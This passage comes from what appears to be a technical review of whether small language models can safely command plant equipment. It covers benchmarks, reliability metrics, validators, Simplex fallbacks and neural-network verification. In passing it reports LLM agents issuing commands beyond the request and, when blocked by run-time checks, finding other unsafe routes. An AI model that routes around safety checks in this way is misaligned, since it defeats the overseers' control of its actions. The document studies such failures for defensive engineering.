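For device commands, the model receives a request and a list of everything installed at the site, and must return the exact commands. An extra command counts as a failure. In 39 of the 116 cases, the site didn't have the requested device, so the right response was to do nothing. The models behaved very differently on these impossible cases, which the overall score doesn't show. Gemma4 E2B issued a command in 87% of them and Qwen3.5 2B in 67%. Qwen3.5 4B never did, but it also did nothing in 73% of the cases where it should have acted. The smallest model returned an empty list in every case, so it got all 39 impossible cases right without recognising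 that the device was missing.

Most of the unwanted commands (53 of 70) named a device that existed at the site. Similarly, a model on the example vessel might be told to start a standby pump the plant doesn't have, and start a different pump instead. Both the command and the pump it started could be on the permitted list.

Kasnesis and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Gemma4 26B and Sonnet 5 on device commands, but this doesn't show that the models are equally good. They differed on five cases, and Sonnet 5 was right in all five. If the models were equally good, all five cases would favor the same model one time in 16, so the test was probably too small to detect the difference.

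The researchers also ran the system live at one of the sites, where a person judged its responses to 46 requests. On 26 direct commands, the fully hosted version succeeded 25 times and the local version 24. On 20 requests for automations, such as switching something on at a set time, the hosted version succeeded 15 times and the local version 12. In one of the more alarming mistakes, the hosted model was asked to turn on the living-room lights whenever a door opened, and it switched on every light in the house. The site had no door sensor.

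This is useful evidence, but one person judged the live trial and knew which version was running, and the local models ran on a computer with 128 GB of memory that NVIDIA supplied through a grant. Controlling lights is also much simpler than controlling a plant, where a command can still affect temperature or pressure ten minutes later. No model had to diagnose a fault in any of the tests.

### What predicts good reasoning

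Supporters of small models often argue that training matters more than size. *Enabling Small Language Models as Efficient and Capable Agents* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, reaches this conclusion in its first study, which covers 72 small models and 17 reasoning tasks. An earlier version of that study, *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* by Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), reports detailed scores. In that version, "small" includes models with up to about 30 billion parameters and larger models that have been compressed.

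Models of the same size can differ widely in reasoning performance. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 91.8% and a Mistral model of the same size scored 54.8%. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to Qwen's much larger training set and more elaborate later training, but they could not isolate the cause because they did not train the models themselves.

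Size still matters a great deal within a model family. The next table shows the scores of Qwen2.5 models on the maths problems and on sorting lists of 8 to 32 numbers, where the model had to return the whole list in the correct order.

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Storage | School maths | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16 | 0.95 GB | 46.8% | 2.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 16 | 2.9 GB | 70.0% | 29.1% |
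| 3 billion | 16 | 5.8 GB | 84.7% | 39.9% |
| 7 billion | 16 | 15 GB | 91.8% | 57.7% |
| 14 billion | 16 | 28 GB | 94.3% | 74.6% |
| 14 billion | 4 | 9.4 GB | 94.7% | 69.6% |
| 32 billion | 16 | 62 GB | 95.4% | 87.2% |
| 32 billion | 4 | 19 GB | 95.7% | 87.3% |

The maths scores level off at around 7 billion parameters, while the sorting scores keep climbing. The reliability a plant loses by using a smaller model therefore depends on how hard the task is, and a result on one task is a poor guide to another. No plant would use a language model to sort numbers, since ordinary software does it perfectly. These models date from 2024 and newer ones score higher, so how scores change with model size is more informative than the scores themselves.

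Quantisation barely harmed the larger models. The 32-billion-parameter model was as good at 4 bits as at 16, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 5 points on sorting and nothing on maths. At 4 bits, the 14-billion-parameter model also beat the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits while taking up less storage. If memory is limited, a larger model at 4 bits may be a better choice than a smaller one at 16 bits. Smaller models lost more from quantisation, which fits the drop Mohammad and colleagues saw in a 3-billion-parameter model.

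Pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters, was far more damaging. It reduced Llama 3.1 8B's maths score from 83.5% to 51.9% and its sorting score from 60.1% to 15.9%, and pruned models sometimes produced nonsense. A supplier that calls a model "compressed" could mean either method, so a plant should ask which was used.

The remaining studies in the thesis are about ways to improve the performance of small models. One found that models trained for reasoning often wrote around 18 times as many tokens on basic maths and were less accurate. This is a reason not to generalise from Alhazmi's pair of runs, in which higher reasoning effort avoided a trip. The last study presents software for small-model agents that did better than three other frameworks on 13 benchmarks. This result doesn't establish how a small model would compare with a large one using the same software.

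### Why average accuracy misleads

A model with an average accuracy of 95% sounds dependable. But an operator who relies on it for every occurrence of a fault needs it to be right every time. Researchers measure this with a score called pass^k, the share of tasks a model completes correctly in all of k attempts under identical conditions, as *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) describes it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent,

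pass^k = p^k.

For p = 0.95 and k = 10, this gives 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60. If the example vessel's vent stuck ten times over the life of the plant, a model that diagnosed it correctly 95% of the time would have about a 40% chance of misdiagnosing it at least once. To have a 95% chance of diagnosing all ten correctly, the model would need to be right about 99.5% of the time.

Two models with the same average can also differ widely on this measure. Suppose both diagnose 90 of 100 faults correctly on average. The first always gets the same 90 right, so its pass^10 is 90%. The second has a 90% chance on each fault every time, so its pass^10 is only 35%. Engineers can test the first model to find the 10 faults it gets wrong and arrange for something else to handle them. They can't do this with the second, because it could get any fault wrong.

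Current agents do badly by this standard. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents deal with emotional customers, even the strongest agent solved only about a third of the tasks in all three attempts. Larger models did not always do better. On the telehealth tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained in that domain tied with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later version of a model Alhazmi used, for the best three-attempt score, 31.4%.

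Repeating a task can give some warning of errors. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, collected 1,140 runs from six models on 19 tasks. Where the models called the same tools in the same order each time, they were correct in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% where the sequence varied. Agreement between runs does not guarantee a correct answer, since about one in ten of the consistent runs was still wrong. The study did not compare models by size.

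### Consistency and confidence by size

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, reports the broadest measurements of reliability. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service, running each model five times on every task. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved substantially but reliability improved only slightly.

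Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run. There may be a less flattering explanation. One part of their consistency score is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36 on that task, and one that succeeds in all five scores 1. So does a model that fails all five. Weak models could therefore earn some of their consistency by failing reliably. A plant should look at consistency and accuracy together.

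Larger models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. If a model reports 90% confidence in each of 100 diagnoses and 70 are correct, its confidence is 20 points too high. Good calibration would help a plant set a confidence threshold below which an operator takes over. For this to work, the model must also be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Newer models had not reliably improved at this, and some of the most recent had got worse on the general-assistant tasks.

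Larger models were also better at handling changed conditions, such as a reworded instruction. This could matter where two suppliers' alarm systems describe the same event differently.

These findings are only tentative evidence about size, because the three companies do not publish parameter counts and the comparison is between their cheaper and more expensive models. Even the cheapest is a hosted model that may be much too large for a plant's own hardware. None of the results measure how well an 8-billion-parameter model running on site would detect its own errors.

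### Judging machinery hazards

Safety engineers have a more direct reason to care about consistency, since two assessments of the same hazard should give the same result. ISO 13849, a machinery safety standard, gives each protective function a required performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest), similar to the safety integrity levels used in process plants. The level depends on whether the injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could avoid the hazard. Each question has two possible answers, so there are only eight combinations.

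In *Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment*, Iyenghar (2025) asked six hosted reasoning models to work out the level for 200 written hazards. Half used the standard's vocabulary, and a safety engineer wrote the other half in ordinary language. Iyenghar tested each model with six kinds of prompt and ran each kind five times.

On hazards described in standard vocabulary, every model was at least 92% accurate when the prompt included the standard's rules. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but left out the rules, accuracy ranged from 40% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 99% for GPT-5 mini. Even at the most repeatable settings the suppliers offered, results varied by about 3 to 5% between runs. In a set of 100 hazards, several would get different levels in different runs, and an auditor could reasonably question which level was correct.

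Some errors had an identifiable cause. One prompt included similar past cases as examples, some of which described avoiding the hazard as "scarcely possible". When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek's model applied that phrase to a noise hazard that people could avoid, and raised the level from b to c. This mistake would lead to unnecessary protection, whereas setting the level too low would leave a machine underprotected. Iyenghar recommends using the model only to answer the three questions and using the standard's own chart to determine the level.

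The paper says model scale was critical to stability, but its results don't establish this. The suppliers have not disclosed most of the models' sizes, and the most expensive model had the worst score in the step-by-step test. Names such as o3-mini and GPT-5 mini don't indicate whether a model would fit on a plant's own server. The study is good evidence that hosted reasoning models can give inconsistent safety judgements and that clear rules in the prompt help, but it doesn't show how much consistency a plant would lose by choosing a smaller model.

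### The missing comparison on a plant

None of the process-control studies described so far varies only model size. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared a small model with GPT-4o on their simulated room, but they had adapted the small model to the task's rules, so the models differed in training as well as size.

Nobody has measured how model size affects the handling of unfamiliar plant faults either, although supporters of large models expect size to matter most there. The closest available evidence comes from school maths problems that researchers altered to catch models out. Srivastava and colleagues found that the alterations lowered the score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 16.4 points and that of the 32-billion-parameter model by 12.7. On a separate test of finding mistakes in worked solutions, the smaller model scored 8.8 out of 100 and the larger one 21.4. Larger models seem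 to do better on unusual problems, but both scores on the second test are too low to give confidence that either model would notice its own wrong diagnosis.

A proper test would run several sizes from one model family on the same simulated faults, including some with no prepared response, and repeat each run often enough to calculate pass^k. This needn't be expensive, since Alhazmi's 39 episodes with DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost less than $3 in model fees.

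## Whether external checks make model size unimportant

Supporters of small models can accept that a larger model makes fewer mistakes and still argue that the difference hardly matters, because a plant acts only on proposals that its validator accepts. If the validator stops every harmful proposal, a weak model may miss chances to recover from a fault, but it can't make the plant less safe. Alhazmi found that removing the validator made no difference to a strong model. Compensating for a weak model's mistakes is a harder test of a validator.

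### A small model trained on heating rules

Wang and colleagues, at the University of Sheffield and Imperial College London, built the room-temperature controller mentioned earlier to test such a combination. At each step of the simulation, the controller chooses one of five settings: strong cooling, normal cooling, off, normal heating or strong heating. The correct choice follows from a short list of rules, in order of priority:

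1. If the temperature reaches a safety limit, apply strong heating or cooling to bring it back.
2. If it is outside the target band, apply normal heating or cooling.
3. If it is inside the band, continue any heating or cooling already under way. Otherwise, switch off.

The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, to apply these rules. The model first imitated 5,000 worked examples from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, mainly to learn the answer format. It then wrote eight answers to each practice situation, and software scored each answer on whether it followed the rules, without measuring the effect on temperature. A correct action scored 1, stopping too early scored −0.5, heating instead of cooling scored −0.75, and an unreadable answer scored −1. Training made the model more likely to produce answers that scored above the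 average for their group of eight.

The trained model proposes an action, and a validator computes the action the rules require. If the two actions match, the proposal takes effect. If they differ, a second small model writes a hint about the mistake without giving the answer, and the first model tries again. Wang and colleagues trained this second model on 5,000 corrections that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the first model's errors. If the first model runs out of attempts, the published algorithm returns the action the rules require.

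The main test consisted of 30 simulated runs of 500 steps each, with starting temperatures, targets and outdoor conditions that were not in the model's training data. The model's decisions matched the rules on an average of 91.5% of steps, with 86.3% in the worst run and 100% in the best. The average time of 3.84 seconds per decision comes from a separate test on 1,500 samples, which also included two large models.

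| Model | Agreement with the rules | Corrections per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B | 96.67% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 93.07% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.47% | 0.09 |

The small model came close to the best large one, but it needed four times as many corrections. The study didn't test the models without the correction loop, so it can't show how much the loop contributed. The nearest comparison is the original Qwen model, which agreed with the rules on only 39.5% of 2,000 steps in the same loop, so checking and hints alone did not make it reliable.

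### The steps that disagreed

Disagreement on 8.5% of 500 steps is about 42 steps a run. According to the algorithm, the software replaced the wrong actions with the correct ones before they reached the room. In that case, the temperature would have followed the rules even if the model had written nonsense.

Wang and colleagues do not say whether the simulations worked this way. In another test, they changed the label for heating power from Q to F. Agreement fell to 74.1%, but the temperature stayed in the target range for 95% of steps. They credit the model's decisions for this, which suggests that some of the disagreeing actions did take effect.

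The room's equation gives an idea of the damage such actions could do. Normal heating and cooling are +5 and −5 units of power, and the room's heat capacity is 20 units, so heating instead of cooling shifts the temperature by

(5 + 5) ÷ 20 = 0.5 °C per unit of time.

The paper does not specify how long a step lasts. If it lasts one unit of time, a single wrong step is minor in a target band 4 °C wide, but eight in a row could move the temperature from one edge of the band to the other. The effect of 42 wrong steps therefore depends on whether they are scattered or consecutive and whether any break the safety rule, neither of which the study reports.

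A more basic limitation is that this validator already contains the right answer, so a plant that had one could apply its rules without the language model. For a fault that nobody has prepared for, a validator can only look for reasons to reject a proposal. Useful evidence therefore has to come from validators that work this way.

### What each check can catch

The next table applies four common checks to the example vessel.

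| Check | Would reject | Could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Output format: software can read the command, and the equipment exists | Starting a pump the plant doesn't have | Starting the wrong pump |
| Range and rate limits | A pressure setpoint of 3.8 bar | A permitted setpoint that makes the fault worse |
| Evidence, authority and procedure | Opening the blowdown valve without a high-pressure reading | A well-documented mistake |
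| Forward simulation | Cutting the feed when this would overheat the reactor | An action that fails because of a fault missing from the simulation |

The first three checks take almost no time, so the model can retry many times. Simulation takes longer and allows only a few attempts, so Vyas and colleagues recommend detailed feedback after each rejection, such as which limit the action would breach, by how much and on which actuator. For slow changes, they also recommend comparing the real process with the prediction after the action has started.

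*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) developed the third check in detail. The model must submit a record of the readings it relied on, the hazard it is addressing and the procedural steps already taken. Software compares the record with a profile of the plant and rules the action out if any essential point fails, however good the rest of the record is. Engineers write the profile by hand, so a wrong limit or a missing procedure in it can lead to wrong verdicts.

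A language model can also judge the proposal. This is easy to set up because it needs no simulator or plant profile, but a judge built on the same model may make the same mistake it is supposed to find.

### Four models and five validators

Vyas and Mercangöz tested most directly whether external checks can replace model size. They ran four models with five levels of validation on the 20 fault scenarios in their simulated acetone plant. Every version first checked that the interface could carry out the command. The table shows how many scenarios ended in a plant stop. Without any supervision, 18 did.

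| Model | No further check | Language-model judge | Simulation | Rule checks | Rule checks and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (hosted) | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The 3-billion-parameter Llama model offers the best support for the argument. With rule checks (the kind used in *ADMITBench*), it had as few stops as Mistral 7B and one fewer than Qwen3 8B with the same checks. But the type of check mattered a great deal, since simulation helped only slightly and having Llama judge its own proposals made the result worse.

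The rule checks probably did more than block bad actions. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, the unchecked Llama model did nothing. With rule checks, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Blocking actions can't make a model act, so the more likely cause is the form the model had to fill in, or the feedback it received when it filled in the form badly. The versions with rule checks also used a language model to plan the response, so Vyas and Mercangöz attribute the improvement to the whole arrangement rather than to checking alone.

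For the other three models, validation made little difference, which may be due more to the benchmark than to the validators. Most versions failed in seven scenarios, which involved a loss of condenser cooling or a leaking drum, and this probably explains why so many finished with exactly seven stops. In most of the other scenarios, an unchecked model of 7 or 8 billion parameters was already good enough. Each combination also ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops could be due to chance.

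Validation mattered more when GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes for as long as a fault lasted. Without further checks, there were nine plant stops. Rule checks or simulation each reduced this to five, while a language-model judge raised it to eleven. In one scenario, a drum was leaking liquid, and the unchecked model lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 when there was no supervisor. The simulation check led to a different action, which preserved the liquid until the leak ended.

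Two features of the study make the validators look better than they would in practice. The simulation was an exact copy of the plant, including the active fault, and the plant's clock stopped while the model and validator worked. Qwen3 8B with rule checks and simulation averaged 6.6 minutes (398 seconds) per decision. When one particular pump fails, the plant stops in 6.9 minutes. The monitoring software took about 2 minutes to confirm that fault in a separate test, so a decision made at the average speed would have come too late. Validators can make a small model safer, but they can also slow decisions enough to remove the speed advantage that was one reason for choosing it.

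### A trusted controller in reserve

All these checks evaluate an action before it takes effect. Run-time assurance also monitors the process and intervenes if it comes too close to danger. The usual version is the Simplex design, which engineers originally proposed for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple trusted controller, and a monitor that selects which controller is in charge.

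Engineers calculate the region of conditions from which the trusted controller can return the process to safe operation. The monitor has to switch over before the process leaves that region. On the example vessel, the monitor might take control from the language model at 3.6 bar and reduce the heating to a fixed low level. The safety instrumented system would still trip the plant if the pressure reached 4.00 bar. Unlike a trip, the switch would let the plant keep running, though probably at lower output.

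Within that region, the safety guarantee does not depend on how good the untrusted controller is, although a weak model would cause more switches and lose more production than a strong one. Misra and colleagues note that a variant called Black-Box Simplex extends the idea to controllers whose internal workings are unavailable, which would suit a language model.

The guarantee depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. A vent stuck at 20% would shrink the region from which the plant can recover, so a monitor designed on the assumption that the vent opens fully could switch too late. The trusted controller also has to work despite the fault. Handing control back to the pressure loop would not help, because it can lower the pressure only through the stuck vent. A trusted fallback is therefore hardest to build for abnormal situations, which are also the main reason for wanting a language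 model.

A cautious calculation certifies a smaller region, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports that this gives the untrusted controller less freedom. A safety filter, an alternative, adjusts individual commands, but it has to solve an optimisation problem during operation and can make the controls chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth. The paper tests a Simplex design with several trusted controllers on a path-following robot. The design kept the robot safe when the researchers introduced faults, both in simulation and on real hardware. The untrusted controller had learned by imitation but was not a language model.

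Du and Chan outline how a similar guarantee might cover a language model that changes setpoints. If the model's errors stay below the largest error the fast control loop can tolerate, the process should remain within a predictable distance of its target. On the vessel, the action interface limits the pressure setpoint to between 2.5 and 3.4 bar, so no model, whatever its size, can be wrong by more than 0.9 bar. Du and Chan call their argument a design template, not a theorem, and find that formal stability proofs are still widely missing.

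### How many harmful actions get through

Without a guarantee of this kind, the plant depends on the model and the validator together:

harmful actions per year = decisions per year × share of proposals that are harmful × share of harmful proposals the validator misses.

A system that makes one decision every two hours makes 4,380 a year. The rates in this example are invented. Suppose 1% of a strong model's proposals are harmful and the validator misses 10% of those. About 4 harmful actions would get through each year. If 5% of a weaker model's proposals were harmful, the same validator would let through about 22. To reduce that to 4, the validator would have to miss only 2% of harmful proposals. A weak model can be as safe as a strong one, but only with a much better validator, which the strong model could use too.

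These actions would not all cause accidents, since the safety instrumented system remains in place. However, some would put extra demands on it.

Few studies measure how much a validator misses. In one offline test, Vyas and Mercangöz had a program submit deliberately inadmissible actions, and the rule checks blocked 12 of 20. They caution that this is not an estimate of performance on arbitrary proposals. If a plant's validator missed 8 in 20, about 18 harmful actions would get past it each year even with the strong model in the example.

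The calculation also assumes that the validator's miss rate doesn't depend on which model it checks. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that it did for programming tasks validated by software tests, where weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed. If the same is true in plants, the weaker model in the example would do worse than 22.

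Retries make this worse. Suppose half of a very weak model's proposals are harmful, the validator misses 10% of those and accepts every good one, and the model keeps trying until something passes. The harmful share of accepted actions would be

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

More attempts would not lower that figure, because each new proposal has the same chance of being wrong and still passing. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that when the tests are imperfect, no number of retries can make a weak model as accurate as a sufficiently strong one. In their experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

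### Sequences of actions and missing faults

A series of actions that are each acceptable can still do harm, as in the two trips that GLM-5.2 caused in Alhazmi's simulation. Vyas and Mercangöz found a similar problem with the stuck vent from the example vessel. With no further check on its proposals, GPT-5 nano repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure setpoint. This upset the balance between the reactor and the equipment downstream, and a drum ran low enough to stop the plant at about 237 minutes, after the original fault had cleared. With a language-model judge checking the proposals, the same thing happened at 246 minutes.

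The simulation check in their strictest validator could pass such a sequence. It scores the plant's safety margin from 1 in normal operation to 0 at a protective limit. It rejects an action that would cross a limit within 30 minutes, or that would leave the margin more than 0.2 lower than doing nothing would. Five consecutive actions that each reduce the margin by 0.19 could all pass, because each comparison starts from the plant's current state, but together they would use up 95% of the margin. On the vessel, where 3.0 bar is normal and 4.00 bar is the limit, the pressure would rise to 3.95 bar. A limit on the total loss of margin over an episode would catch this.

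Blocking actions also does not guarantee that the agent completes its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents and found that run-time checks cover only single steps or short periods. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, often because they found another unsafe route. Dantas and colleagues stress that this result needs independent replication. A plant's action interface leaves fewer alternative routes than an office computer does, so the 5% figure may not apply to plants.

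The validator can also accept a useless action if its simulation omits a fault. Suppose the vent is stuck but the validator simulates a healthy one. The model proposes a lower pressure setpoint, the simulated vent opens and the pressure falls, so the validator accepts the action. The real vent does not move, and the plant loses time it needed for a better response. This could not happen with the exact copy that Vyas and Mercangöz used. A real plant's simulation would include the fault only if something had already diagnosed it correctly, so the check depends partly on the reasoning it is supposed to check.

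### Taking a vote

Self-consistency tries to make the proposal itself more reliable by taking the most common of several answers. If each of five answers is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 99.1%.

Answers from one model are unlikely to be independent, because they come from the same parameters and the same description of the plant. Suppose 5% of situations fool the model every time, and its other errors are independent. For an average of 90%, each answer must be right 94.7% of the time in the remaining situations. Voting raises that to almost 99.9%, but overall accuracy only reaches

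0.95 × 99.9% ≈ 95%.

Even a hundred votes could not raise the model's accuracy above 95%. The remaining errors would be unanimous, so an operator who treated agreement as a sign of confidence would trust the model most in the situations it always gets wrong.

Engineers have long faced this problem in other equipment. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating a component offers little protection against design faults, which are common in learned components, and recommends combining different algorithms or sensors instead. For the vessel, a vote between a language model and conventional fault-diagnosis software would probably be more useful than five votes from the same model. Repeated votes are pointless at some settings. Vyas and Mercangöz ran their local models at a temperature of zero, where a model always chooses the most probable token, so five answers to the same prompt should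 be virtually identical.

### Handing hard cases to a larger model

A plant could instead pass hard cases to a larger model, as Belcak and colleagues propose for software agents, but it would need a way to recognise which cases are hard.

Suppose a small model misdiagnoses 10 of 100 faults. A trigger flags 7 of those 10, along with 9 of the 90 that the small model diagnosed correctly, so the larger model receives 16 cases. Even if it diagnoses all 16 correctly, the 3 errors the trigger missed remain. A better trigger could catch some of these errors, but improving the larger model wouldn't help because it never receives them.

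Several signals could serve as a trigger, but all have weaknesses. Repeated rejections by the validator show that the small model is producing bad proposals, but they don't reveal harmful proposals that the validator accepts. Disagreement between votes misses cases where all the votes agree on a wrong answer. Software that detects unusual readings will flag almost any fault, including a failed pump that the small model could have handled. The model's stated confidence is convenient to use, but Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were not reliably better at being less confident when they were wrong.

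Misra and colleagues make it easier for a model to request help by counting "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions. In one of their test cases, the model has no authority to make the necessary change, so escalating is the only acceptable answer. They also recommend measuring how often a system is wrong on the cases it answers, at different levels of confidence. This would show whether a confidence threshold separates easy cases from hard ones.

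The larger model may not solve the case either. Vyas and Mercangöz compared diagnoses from GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini when the monitoring software first confirmed a fault. GPT-5 mini ranked a true fault first in 18 of 20 scenarios, compared with 15 for GPT-5 nano. But when they gave both models a selection of failed scenarios, in several trials both kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a drum that was already draining.

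Handing over also takes time, and the plant needs a plan in case no answer arrives. The system in *From Detection to Action* passes control to a safety fallback if it finds no acceptable plan within a set period, which avoids relying on a second model. None of the process-control studies described so far tests a handover from a small model to a large one. Plant operators could estimate the benefit by replaying recorded faults and counting how many of the small model's wrong answers would trigger a handover.

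## Whether smaller models are easier to verify

External checks let some harmful actions through, so a plant would also want assurance about the model itself. One argument for small models is that they are easier to verify, but engineers use that word for four different jobs:

- proving that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a given range
- proving that a model's decisions keep a simplified version of the plant out of danger
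- checking each output before it takes effect
- reproducing a past decision for an audit.

A validator checks outputs by examining the proposed action, not the model's parameters, so this task works the same way for a model of any size. The other three tasks depend more on the model.

Both kinds of proof are forms of formal verification, which shows mathematically that a stated property holds for every case covered by a model of the system. Testing, such as the 2,000 reactor runs by Lee and colleagues, checks only the cases somebody tried.

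### Proving a property of the network

A neural network is a series of multiplications, additions and simple functions, so a verifier can take a range for each input and calculate a range that must contain the output. If every value in the output range satisfies the required property, the property holds for every input in the chosen ranges, including untested ones.

Suppose a tiny network reads how far the example vessel's pressure is above its setpoint, x, and calculates how many percentage points to open the vent:

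y = max(0, 10x) − max(0, 8x).

Engineers want a proof that the network never closes the vent by more than 1 point when x is between 0 and 0.2 bar. Over this range y is 2x, so the output lies between 0 and 0.4 and the property holds. However, the simplest verifier bounds each term separately. The first term is at least 0 and the second is at most 1.6, so subtracting them gives a lower bound of −1.6. This is below the −1 limit, so the proof fails.

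The bound is too loose because the two terms can't take those values at the same x. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, describes tighter but more complicated bounds that take more computation. Splitting the range of x also tightens the bound. For x between 0 and 0.1, the lower bound on the output is −0.8. For x between 0.1 and 0.2, it is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Both are above −1, which completes the proof. But splitting takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of each input gives 32 pieces for 5 inputs and more than 10¹⁵ for 50.

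An annual competition shows what these methods can currently do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compared 13 tools on networks from many fields. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines tight bounds with splitting. The table gives some of α,β-CROWN's results. A case counts as solved if the tool either proves the property or finds an input that violates it.

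| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
| Classifying images (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Classifying images (transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

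The VGG16 result looks only weakly encouraging for small language models. A model with 360 million parameters has just 2.6 times as many as VGG16, but the VGG16 set had only 18 cases, and some of them allowed only a single pixel to change.

Language models are transformers, in which the calculation for each token draws on the other tokens, and this adds kinds of calculation that are hard to bound. The transformers in the competition were simplified versions with two or three layers, yet the winner solved only 61.5% of their cases within the limit of 100 seconds per case. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed this set and left out cases that were easy to prove or disprove, so the figure would probably be higher on a random selection. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases, but the set contained few cases with known violations, so a faulty proof could easily go unnoticed. The organisers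 also penalised 10 of ACT's results on other networks.

A language model with 360 million parameters is about 4,700 times the size of the largest of these transformers, and one with 7 billion is about 92,000 times the size. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint on verifying large GPT models, but the competition included no models of that kind. Its sentence classifier does use a separate language model to convert each sentence into numbers, but the proof covers only the 4,000-parameter network that takes those numbers as input.

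Language models also raise two verification problems that don't depend on size. First, a proof about one pass through the network covers only one token, but 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 1,000 passes, each dependent on the earlier ones. Second, a range of inputs is natural for a pixel but not for text, because the model processes "3.2 bar" and "3.3 bar" as different tokens rather than neighbouring points on a scale. Limiting the reply to one token from a short list of actions would remove the first problem but not the second.

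Smaller networks are easier to verify, but the networks small enough to benefit are mostly special-purpose, such as a collision-avoidance network with 13,000 parameters. Even a small language model is still much too large to verify.

### Proving a property of the decisions

A second method examines the model's choices without analyzing the network's internal calculations. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) start from a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of a system, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state. They then ask the model what it would do in every state it can reach.

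1. Software describes the starting state in a prompt, and the model replies.
2. A parser converts the reply into one of the permitted actions, or uses a default action if it can't read the reply.
3. The software adds every state to which that action could lead and asks the model about each new one.
4. When no new states appear, a program called Storm checks the result against a safety formula.

By step 4 the model has chosen one action for every reachable state, which leaves only the probabilities of moving between states. This is a Markov chain, and Storm can calculate the exact probability that it ever enters a dangerous state. The safety formula sets a limit on that probability. For example,

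P<0.2 [F tripped]

means that the probability of eventually reaching the state "tripped" must be below 0.2.

One version of the example vessel has three states: high pressure, normal pressure and tripped. It starts at high pressure, and the episode ends when the pressure returns to normal or the plant trips. The table gives invented probabilities for each ten-minute step.

| Action at high pressure | Returns to normal | Stays high | Trips |
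|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the temperature | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cut the feed | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The software has to ask the model about only one state, high pressure. If the model chooses to lower the temperature, the plant either trips in the first step or stays at high pressure and faces the same risk again. The probability p of a trip is therefore

p = 0.1 + 0.2p, so p = 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125,

which meets the limit of 0.2. If the model chooses to cut the feed, p = 0.3 + 0.4p, which gives 0.5, and the check fails. No sampling is involved, so the answer is exact, but only for a plant that really has these probabilities.

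### Five small models on three games

Gross and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, all running on one ordinary computer. The tasks were simple simulated games. In Taxi, the model must reach a filling station before the fuel runs out. In Frozen Lake, it must cross a 4-by-4 grid of ice with four holes, and it slips sideways on two-thirds of its moves. In Stock Market, it trades shares and must avoid losing everything. The table gives the exact probability of the bad outcome in each game, and the results for conventional controllers that learned each game by trial and error.

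| Model | Runs out of fuel | Falls through the ice | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
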